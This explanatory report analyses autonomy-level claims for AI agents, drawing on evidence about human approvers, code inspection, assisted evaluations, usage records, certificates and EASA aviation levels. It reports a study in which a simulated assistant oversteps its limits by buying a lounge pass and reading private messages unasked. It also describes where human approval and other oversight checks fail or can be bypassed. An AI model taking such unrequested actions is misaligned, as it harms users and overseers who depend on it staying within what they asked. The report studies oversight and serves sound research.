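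Giving every driver more time doesn't fully solve the problem. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when the car allows more time than the driver needs, but worsen when it allows far too much. Some earlier work suggests that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Requests can also come much too late, as in the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, where two cars gave their drivers about half a second before leaving the lane. That would be a problem for any driver who relies on the warning, whatever the SAE level.

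These experiments measure how drivers respond. They don't compare crash rates at levels 3 and 4, so they can't show that level 3 is more dangerous overall. But they make the word "never" in the argument for order very hard to defend, because in some situations a level 4 car would have stopped by itself, while in a level 3 car the driver has to respond within seconds and may take twenty.

### How well people review an agent's actions

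Agents rarely need an answer within seconds, so approvers could take their time, but the evidence suggests that many decide very quickly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% of prompts approved, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Neither figure alone is strong evidence of inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is more suggestive because it means they do object when they engage with what they read.

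Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

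Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and might have checked commands more carefully if their own files could have been deleted. Anthropic's production data also favor the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

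An approver who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands is still better than none if everything else stays the same, so inattention alone doesn't refute the argument for order. But her approval may replace a better safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, manual review let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11%, so an integrator who switched from the check to manual review would make the agent less autonomous and much less safe.

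Extra questions can also take attention away from the important ones. Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks the clerk only about payments, and the integrator makes it also ask about every email it reads and every supplier it looks up. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this lowers the agent's most independent actions from level 8 to level 5. If the clerk's attention fell as the testers' did, from 17% to 5%, the share of wrong payments that get past her would rise from 83% to 95%, so adding human involvement would have raised the risk.

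A provider that relies on an attentive approver can also be badly wrong at the level it tested. The hypothetical contract for the accounts-payable agent relies on the clerk rejecting nine in ten wrong drafts. If she caught only 13.6%, about one in 11,600 payments would be misdirected, instead of one in 100,000. She would probably do better, because comparing two account numbers is easier than judging a shell command, but the provider would need to measure her rejection rate before relying on nine in ten.

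### More evidence on approvers

Like software testers, people without software backgrounds approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on each action separately and let through 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. Thirty of the 96 were a telephone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the share is about a third.

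Another of Yan's groups wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. These participants answered fewer prompts during the day than the people who approved everything individually, and they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. This supports the argument for order, since the group with more approvals to give stopped more. But the rule writers also blocked 14.5 points less than a group whose prompts came from an automated reviewer, even though they set four rules and answered slightly more prompts (10.9 on average against 10.0), which is evidence against the argument. The 14.5-point gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with 34 to 44 people per group, the study can't settle whether the argument is right.

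Programmers do not reliably notice when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The programmers, who knew the checks covered only basic functionality, fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The clerk's statement that she checks every draft is therefore weak evidence that she does.

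A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had just done a task with an obvious error, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds in practice, an approver will be least alert after a long run of good drafts, which is the usual situation with a good model.

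Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that scales of user roles miss how demanding the roles are. An approver has to judge each action as an expert would, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. They also argue that agents are subject to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, in which operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in as the machine does more. This is a position paper, but if they are right, even the clerk who took part in the provider's tests may be a worse approver a year later. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they already skip the reasoning an agent displays, because it takes too long to read or there is too much of it.

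Most of these results come from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole field, which it finds split between controlled studies, mostly of artificial checking tasks, and purely conceptual work. An accountant who will have to explain a missing €40,000 has reasons to concentrate that a paid tester lacks. The experiments show that careless approval is common enough that a provider has to rule it out, but they don't establish how often the manufacturer's clerk will miss a forged invoice.

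### People who add mistakes of their own

Besides failing to catch the agent's errors, the person can make new ones. Feng and colleagues concede in their discussion of L5 that if the information is too complex for the user to follow, involving her may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Let $e$ be the share of the agent's drafts that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong drafts that the person catches, and $h$ the share of correct drafts that she spoils. The share of invoices that end in a wrong payment is then

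$$r = e(1 - c) + (1 - e)h.$$

Without her it would be $e$, so her involvement raises the risk whenever

$$h > \frac{e\,c}{1 - e}.$$

For the accounts-payable agent, $e$ is one in 10,000 and $c$ is 0.9. If the clerk types in the account numbers herself and gets more than about one in 11,000 wrong, the manufacturer would be safer without her. A clerk who can only approve or reject has $h = 0$, so she can't cause this problem. The threshold falls as the model improves, because the clerk has fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to make her own. If a provider releases a better model, its claim could therefore stop carrying down to levels where it used to hold.

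*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to testing the argument for order directly. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight or setting an alarm. The agent had the same tools and simulated environment throughout. Depending on the condition, users could edit the agent's plan, correct each action as it came, do both, or do neither. Involvement helped users repair faulty plans and execution errors, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also increased their mental workload and did not help them judge when to trust the result. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, and made many errors for users to repair. By the calculation above, involvement would look less helpful with a stronger model.

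Agents often perform better with a person in the loop than alone, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems where this happened. But the paper's first study shows that being able to intervene can help very little. Twelve employees of a technology company supervised a web-browsing agent, and they could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. On one task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the twelve attempts that ran to completion ended with a wrong answer. In a later study with another twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

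More human involvement probably reduces many risks in many deployments, so the order of the levels is a reasonable rule of thumb. It is not a reliable basis for claiming that an agent is safe "up to level N", because that claim assumes more involvement reduces the risks in every deployment.

### The calculator and the bank credentials

The argument for treating an autonomy level as sufficient is that the level determines a person's role, and that role determines which errors turn into harm, so two deployments at the same level carry similar risk. If that is right, a provider can test one agent at L4 and apply the result to all other agents at that level.

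In their discussion of terms, Feng and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs unsupervised in the background all day, performing large numbers of calculations, so it is highly autonomous, but it can do almost nothing. An agent that holds the login details for a company's bank account and asks a person before every transfer is much less autonomous, but it could empty the account with one bad approval. Ranking the two by autonomy level would wrongly identify the calculator agent as the greater risk.

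That comparison is between different levels, but a claim can also fail to carry between two agents at the same level. The calculator agent and a payment agent whose user can only read its log and switch it off are both at L5. A wrong sum from the calculator agent may mislead somebody later, whereas the payment agent can lose real money in the next minute. The provider could learn nothing about the payment agent from any amount of testing on the calculator agent. Gartner makes the general point in the IT-Online article, warning that failures are most likely where companies confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. It offers this as advice to clients, without data.

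Results can also vary with the approver. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. These groups had only six and seven people, so the exact figures mean little. But the programmers all had the same role and the same agent, so a scale that assigns levels to deployments would put them all at the same level.

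### One click from L4 to L5

Feng and colleagues give a second example, about the safety frameworks in which AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one threshold is whether an agent can generate its own revenue. An L5 agent does so unaided and counts as dangerous. An L4 agent fails because it needs its user's approval at some point, so it counts as safer. But if a single approval would have let it succeed, the two agents carry similar risks.

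For a provider, the example is mainly a warning about how to run the test. If nobody is there to approve the L4 agent's actions, it gets stuck, and the provider reports that it caused no harm. The integrator then deploys it with a user who approves nearly everything. Both the test and the deployment are at L4, but the deployed agent can cause harm that the test did not show. If the user approved a dangerous scheme as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the L4 agent would carry 86% of the L5 agent's risk.

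An approver can also change what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues note the security risk of an L4 agent storing its user's passwords. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reaches a login screen on a supplier's website and the clerk gives it her password, which also opens the company's purchasing system. The agent's level hasn't changed, but it can now get into the purchasing system, an ability the provider never tested.

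### What the provider can do, and what it costs

The obvious repair is to specify the tools and the environment in the claim, as a usage specification does for cars. "Up to L4, with these four tools and this mailbox" no longer covers an agent with other people's bank credentials. But whenever the integrator adds a tool, the claim stops applying until someone tests the agent again. The provider can't simply add "or fewer tools" to the claim either. Without the tool that looks up supplier records, the agent can do less, but it also can't compare the account number on an invoice with the one on file, so it may pay more forged invoices.

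The provider can also limit the claim to a named harm, such as a payment to a wrong account. This makes the levels easier to order, because it is much easier to show that a change in the clerk's role can't increase one kind of harm than to show that it can't increase any. But the claim then leaves out other harms. For example, a clerk who rejects every draft prevents all payments to wrong accounts, but the suppliers stop delivering because they aren't paid. Someone still has to decide which harms matter to the manufacturer, and the provider knows less about that than the integrator does.

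Finally, the provider can test the claim at every level instead of inferring it from results at another. It could adapt the method Feng and colleagues propose for grading agents. In that method, an evaluator runs an agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement, then repeats them with a little more involvement each round until the agent succeeds often enough. A provider could use the same rounds to count harms at each level. Feng and colleagues warn that the method may be costly, since an L1 agent would take five rounds.

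Testing each level directly may be impractical for rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that at most one payment in 100,000 is misdirected, the provider needs about 300,000 test payments without a single error. At the manufacturer's sixty invoices a day, one clerk would need twenty years to test a single level. The provider could instead measure the model's error rate automatically, measure separately what share of planted errors a clerk misses, and multiply the two. This is feasible, but it assumes that the clerk catches the model's own errors as often as planted ones, and a convincing forgery may well get past both the model and the clerk.

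### The version that survives

One form of downward inference needs no assumption about how attentive the clerk is. The provider runs its test with a script in her place that approves every draft. Suppose at most one invoice in 10,000 then ends in a payment to a wrong account. If a real clerk can only approve or reject drafts, she can't increase the number of wrong payments, however inattentive she is, because the script would have approved every payment she approves.

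This works under a few restrictions. The harm must come from an action that she can block, which excludes late payments. The agent must not answer a rejection with a new draft, or she could turn down a correct one and approve a wrong one in its place. Her approval must not replace another safeguard, and she must not give the agent new powers, such as a password. Write $D \preceq D_0$ if deployment $D$ meets these restrictions and differs from the tested deployment $D_0$ only in letting people block more actions. For a named harm $H$, the surviving claim is

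$$\text{for every deployment } D: \quad D \preceq D_0 \;\Rightarrow\; C_H(D),$$

where $C_H(D)$ means that $H$ is no more frequent in $D$ than the provider found in its test.

The formula no longer includes the level number. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this inference can extend a claim from L5 to L4, because an approver of this kind adds only the power to refuse. It can't extend the claim to L3, where the user's comments change what the agent does, or to L2, where the user edits its work, or to L1, where the user plans the work and starts each action. A provider that wants to cover those levels has to test them. If it has tested all four levels from L1 to L4 with the same tools and environment and for the same harm, it can write "up to L4" as shorthand for those results.

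The manufacturer also gets a weaker promise, because the provider can no longer assume that the clerk will catch any wrong drafts. Someone has to measure how many wrong drafts this clerk rejects before the provider can claim the better figure of one in 100,000.

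## Whether an outsider can determine an agent's level

If a provider has done enough testing to claim "up to L4" on Feng and colleagues' scale, the integrator has to show that its own agent is at L4 or below. The provider, an auditor, or the manufacturer whose money the agent spends may want to check this, though none of them built the agent. For cars, SAE leaves the level to the manufacturer because no set of tests can establish it. Researchers have tried to establish the level of AI agents by reading their code, running them with a helper, recording how people use them, and grading their documentation.

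### Reading the code

An outsider can learn much of what an agent's developer intended by reading its source code, without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to grade applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models with tools and with each other. It scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of them, actions and environment, concern the agent's potential impact, and the other three concern oversight.

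| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated container | Internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, up to a maximum number | No maximum | 0.67 |
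| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

Most of the scores depend on one or two settings. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", and an inspector can find it by searching the code.

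Three researchers scored ten applications. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Across all attributes it was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. Agreement was lowest on actions, because developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, and the raters had to find these.

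The low figure for actions makes the disagreement look larger than it probably was. If $P$ is the share of comparisons in which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Eight of the ten applications ended up with the highest score for actions and two with the middle score. If the raters used the scores in about those proportions, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 means that they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% agreement for the human in the loop. That is respectable for a pilot, but two raters would still disagree about the human's part in roughly one in six applications.

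A setting can be easier to find than to interpret. Cihon and colleagues say that two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that run without one. Their scoring rules give mixed settings the middle score, yet in their final scores they rated GraphRAG as having the lowest autonomy for this attribute and Dream Team the highest. Perhaps the person supplies the main input in one and is only a fallback in the other, but the setting doesn't show that difference.

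An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. With these settings, the accounts-payable agent would send a payment unless the clerk vetoed it in time, instead of waiting for her approval. An inspector who found only the "always" setting would report a human approver and miss the payments that go out while the clerk is away.

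The method also produces five scores instead of one level. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, always consults its user, but it can run any code, it has access to the internet and the host machine, and its agents can have any number of interactions. A provider could set a separate limit for each attribute. These limits would give more information about the risk than a single number, but the provider's claim would no longer have the form "up to level N".

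Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact, which determines the level on their scale. If the model composes its questions as it works, the code may not show whether it will ask for preferences, as at L3, or only for approval, as at L4. The code also shows which options a program offers but not which ones people choose. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users of that coding agent could approve every file change and command themselves, leave the checking to an automated classifier, or skip the checks altogether.

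Code inspection works best when ordinary code enforces the human's role. An inspector can confirm that the accounts-payable agent never sends an unapproved draft by reading the send tool and everything else that can reach the bank. But the inspector needs access to the code, and many companies don't give it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 23 of which were fully closed source.

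### Running the agent with a helper on standby

Feng and colleagues propose to grade an agent by the least help it needs to succeed, in a test they call an assisted evaluation. The helper can be a person or another AI agent. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a threshold T for success.
2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at L5.
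3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who gives approvals and rejections, as at L4.
4. If it still falls short, the user also gives feedback and preferences, as at L3, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches T.
5. The user keeps a record of the help given, and the evaluator compares this record with the scale's descriptions to assign a level.

Write $s(\ell)$ for the agent's success rate when the user is as involved as at level $\ell$. The test then comes down to

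$$\text{measured level} = \max\{\ell : s(\ell) \ge T\}.$$

In an invented example, the threshold is 80%, and an agent completes 62% of the tasks alone, 71% when the user gives approvals, and 84% when it can also consult the user. The agent first reaches the threshold with consultation, so it is graded L3.

The level depends heavily on the threshold. With the same three scores, the agent would be L4 at a threshold of 70% and L5 at 60%. Feng and colleagues leave the threshold open, so a provider and an integrator would have to agree on it, and on the tasks, before the level meant the same to both. They would also need a fairly large test. With 100 tasks, the 84% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the agent's true rate is above 80%. It would take about 320 tasks to reduce the margin to four points.

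To save rounds, the evaluator may start at the level where the agent seems to belong and reduce the help after each success. This assumes that less help never improves the score. Suppose another agent scores 85% with consultation (L3), 78% with approvals (L4) and 86% alone (L5), because the approver sometimes rejects good work. An evaluator who starts with no help would grade it L5, but one who starts at L3 would see it fail at L4 and grade it L3.

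Feng and colleagues describe the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it, so it is unknown whether two evaluators with different helpers would give an agent the same grade. They might not, because helpers who differ in expertise, patience and attention would presumably give the agent different amounts of help.

### The same agent with a stronger model

Suppose the provider releases a stronger model. The integrator installs it in the agent graded L3 and changes nothing else. In the next test, the agent completes 85% of the tasks alone, so its grade rises to L5 even though its design hasn't changed.

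Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure autonomy separately from capability, but in this example only the change in capability affected the test result. *Defining AI Agents* describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and on that definition a better model should raise it. But then an integrator can't keep its agent at a chosen level, because the provider's next release may change that level.

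The test can also grade an agent too low, which is more dangerous for a safety claim. The first version of the agent was graded L3 because it did badly alone, not because anything made it consult its user. If its design allows it to run without her, the integrator can deploy it that way, and it will fail at 38% of its tasks with nobody checking. A provider whose claims hold "up to L3" would still seem to have covered this agent.

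The best reply is that the test does respond to design when the design actually restricts the agent. If the clerk's approval is missing, the accounts-payable agent can't send a single payment. It would score 0% alone with any model, however capable, and would reach L5 only if the integrator removed the approval step. The agent in the numerical example could score 85% alone only because its design already let it finish without help. The weaker model had the same freedom but couldn't make good use of it. On this view the test finds whichever limit is lower, the one set by the design or the one set by the model's ability:

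$$\text{measured level} = \min(\text{design level},\ \text{capability level}).$$

The example agent's result was 3 with the weaker model, the lower of 5 and 3, and 5 with the stronger model, where both values were 5. The agent's design was at L5 in both tests, but the first test did not show it.

Given this reply, the procedure can still find the design level, but only if the model is good enough for the tasks. An evaluator should therefore use the strongest model that the agent might run on, or tasks easy enough that the model's ability doesn't limit the result. A grade obtained with a weak model should count only as a minimum, so an integrator can't use it to prove that its agent is at L3 *or below*.

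Feng and colleagues' wording suggests another repair. They say at one point that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, and at another that it should find the minimum it *needs*. An agent that could score 85% alone may still ask its user twenty questions because its developer told it to. Counting requests would put it at L3, which matches the developer's intention better. But if the agent asks those questions only because of an instruction in the prompt, a new model may follow the instruction differently and ask two questions instead of twenty. The level would then really have changed, even though the integrator had not changed the design.

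### What usage records show

Tests before release can't show how people will use an agent once they are accustomed to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude through Claude Code and the public API. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026,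 then fell somewhat.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users are still watching. But they may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more corrections however people supervised, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out, so better models probably aren't the whole explanation.

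The same software can be under different supervision in March and in October, which is a problem for a safety claim. Suppose a company gives its programmers such an agent, and each of them runs five sessions a day. Each would reach 750 sessions after 150 working days, or about seven months. If they behaved like the users in Anthropic's data, a check would find automatic approval in about one in five sessions in the first week and two in five seven months later. If the provider had tested its claim only with a person approving each action, the claim would apply to fewer sessions every month without any change to the code. The default can change too. Anthropic later made its automated check the default, so a user who has never opened the settings may have stopped being an approver after an update.

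A strict reader of Feng and colleagues could answer that the level hasn't drifted, because it depends on the design and automatic approval was always part of the design. That answer is useful because it gives the integrator a rule, which is to grade an agent by the least supervised setting its users can select. The integrator can lower the level by removing that setting. The accounts-payable clerk can't turn off her approval step, so her habits can't change the agent's level, although they can change how carefully she reads.

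Anthropic is more sceptical. It calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" that depends on the model, the user and the product together, and says that tests before release can't fully characterise it. That is true of how much independence people will give an agent. But the product limits how much they can give, and for a claim that autonomy stays below some level, that limit matters more than average use.

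The result also depends on which tasks the auditor observes. On the public interface, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex. In Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An auditor who watched an agent only on simple tasks could therefore overestimate how often people supervise it and underestimate how often it asks for clarification.

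### How little the provider sees of other companies' agents

Anthropic has records of complete sessions for Claude Code because it makes both the model and the product. When another company builds the agent, Anthropic sees individual tool calls and the text around them but cannot reliably join separate requests into one session. A provider therefore has the poorest records for agents built by other companies, which is where it most needs them.

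Anthropic had Claude estimate what it could from 998,481 such calls. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. When Anthropic's staff checked the method, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

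This check also couldn't catch the opposite error, in which a supervised agent appears unsupervised. A person may review the agent's work later, in a system the model can't access. The accounts-payable clerk, for example, approves payments on a screen in the banking system. The provider's records would show that the model drafted a payment, but they might contain nothing about her. A provider that relied on them could accuse the manufacturer of running an unsupervised agent, even though the clerk clicks "approve" sixty times a day. The provider could also fail to notice if she stopped approving payments.

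### Grading from published descriptions

An outsider with no access to the code, the agent or the usage records can still read what the developer has published. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, did this on a large scale. They reviewed 274 papers on AI agents and computer security, and graded the system in each paper by how much authority its designers meant it to have:

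- Level 0 systems only make recommendations.
- Level 1 systems assist a human operator.
- Level 2 systems carry out parts of a job alone but need approval at critical points.
- Level 3 systems do the whole job with little or no human intervention.

Shahriar and colleagues left out 53 papers, mostly benchmarks, surveys and theoretical work, because these had no system of their own to grade. Of the other 221, they placed 148 at Level 3, 34 at Level 2, 26 at Level 1 and 13 at Level 0. Attack systems were more autonomous than defence systems, with 39 of 47 at Level 3 compared with 5 of 35. They suggest that defenders are more cautious because a wrong move, such as disconnecting a network, can do a lot of damage to the organisation they are protecting.

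A finding like that can hold even if many of the grades are wrong. Even if ten of the 39 attack systems really belonged at Level 2, 62% of the attack systems would still be at Level 3, against 14% of the defensive ones. Grading errors matter more to a provider or an integrator, who needs the right grade for one particular agent. Shahriar and colleagues don't report a rate of agreement between readers alongside these counts, and readers could reasonably disagree about the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. An agent that pays most invoices alone but asks about those over €10,000 needs approval at a critical point, which suggests Level 2. If only one invoice in 500 is that large, the agent also works with little human intervention, which suggests Level 3.

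Staufer and colleagues rated the 30 products in their index on Feng and colleagues' scale, and Feng co-wrote the index. They worked from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and didn't test how the agents behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Many products received a range instead of a single level. ChatGPT Agent is at L2 to L4, and Perplexity's browser agent Comet is at L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, is at L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and at L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. The ranges seem fair for products with several modes, but they make a claim that holds "up to L3" hard to apply. Such a claim would cover only some of what ChatGPT Agent does, and the user might not know which mode she was using.

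The entry for Breeze also shows that Staufer and colleagues graded mainly by behaviour. The original scale requires an L5 agent to have an emergency off-switch, yet Breeze is one of four products for which they found no documented way to stop the agent. Someone who graded by the required controls might have decided that Breeze doesn't qualify for L5 or any other level.

The index's requirement that a product have at least intermediate autonomy raises a similar doubt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define intermediate autonomy as doing most tasks independently while still relying on a person for critical decisions, and Staufer and colleagues equate this with L2. But at L2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work. An agent that does most of the work and returns only for critical decisions sounds more like L3 or L4. If a team that includes someone who helped write the scale can match the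 levels in this surprising way, an integrator working alone could easily do the same.

The index reports disagreement only for all its fields combined. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team found and resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. The fields cover 45 kinds of information about each product, including simple facts such as its release date. Only 30 of them contain an autonomy level, so in principle all 30 could be among the 37. Each annotator was also responsible for certain kinds of information across all the products. This makes the grades consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that a different reader would have chosen the same ones.

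The three raters' grades for the AutoGen applications therefore remain the clearest evidence of how well people agree about an agent's autonomy. The raters had the source code and only three grades to choose from, so people may well agree less when they use marketing pages and manuals to rate agents on a five-level scale.

### Autonomy certificates and autonomy cases

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for agents. This body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. The agent's developer, usually the integrator, would give it a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is structured like a safety case but is meant to show that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. If the results matched the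 case, it would issue a certificate for that level. Otherwise, it would ask the developer to change the agent or improve the case.

The developer has to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where the user and the agent can divide the work in new ways. They expect renewal to be quick after minor changes.

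Ending the certificate whenever the model changes is prudent, because models given the same instructions differ in when they stop for help. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is a matter of design. If the level depended only on the design, a new model would not change it, and the certificate would not need renewal. The rule also burdens integrators. If a provider released four models a year, every integrator would have to recertify four times or keep running an old model to keep its certificate.

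Proving that an agent is no higher than a given level is much easier for some agents than for others. If code blocks every payment the clerk hasn't approved, the certifier can read the code and try to get around it. If the integrator has only instructed the model to ask first, the certifier has to rely on samples. If the agent asked every time in 3,000 test payments, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that it fails to ask at most once in 1,000 payments. At sixty invoices a day, that would still allow an unapproved payment about every 17 working days. Feng and colleagues set no limit, so the certifier would have to decide how many unapproved payments an agent may make and still count as L4.

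Developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A purchasing agent might then refuse to deal with a payment agent certified for L5. It would need some assurance that it was dealing with the agent the certifier had tested, since anybody could copy a certificate into another agent's metadata. Staufer and colleagues found that one of the 30 products, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can verify where they came from. This kind of signature shows which product sent a request, but not which settings its user chose.

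Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates but don't name any that a certifier has issued. Staufer and colleagues list assurance standards for the products in their index. These standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, mostly concern security and management, and none certifies an autonomy level. Feng worked on both papers, so Staufer and colleagues would probably have mentioned autonomy certificates if any of these products had held one at the end of 2025.

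## How regulators and model providers state limits on autonomy now

Autonomy certificates for AI agents are still a proposal, but developers in European aviation already assign levels to AI systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules, uses these levels to decide what evidence it expects. EASA set out the levels in March 2024, in Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to EASA (2026), this draft also explores Level 3, "advanced automation", and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA still described Issue 03 as proposed in September, so Issue 02 is the latest final version.

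### Six levels of human authority

EASA starts from the four stages of a task that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded separately. It then asks how authority is divided between the system and its user, where authority means the ability to make a decision without the other's approval.

| EASA level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | A better cockpit display of nearby traffic |
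| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose an action | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when necessary | Limited, after an alert | One person on the ground managing several drones |
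| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user | Not applicable | A fully autonomous flight |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information without interacting with a user or contributing to a decision.

At 2A and 2B, the user must be able to intervene in everything the system decides or does. An automatic landing system that decides to continue the landing is at 2A because the pilot can still abort and go around. A virtual co-pilot is at 2B because it makes some decisions itself and can redistribute tasks with the pilot during the flight. At 3A, the user can overrule the system only where safety requires it.

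EASA gives rules for classifying awkward cases, which most agent scales leave to the reader. The developer classifies a system by the main tasks it performs with its users and avoids splitting these into small functions, since no one is expected to supervise each function. If several levels apply, the developer uses the highest, and if in doubt, assumes the higher level. The classification is also static, so a system that can operate at 2B stays at 2B even if the crew uses it in a more restricted mode for most of the flight.

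On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the accounts-payable agent was at 5 for its payments and 8 for its searches. EASA's rules would give it a single level, because the searches are only steps in the task of paying invoices. The clerk decides on each payment and the agent then sends it, which should put the agent at 1B or 2A. EASA's wording is inconsistent about which. According to its explanation of 1B, only the user carries out the chosen action, which points to 2A. But according to a note, a Level 1 system may also act automatically without this affecting its level. Because of this doubt, the developer has to choose 2A.

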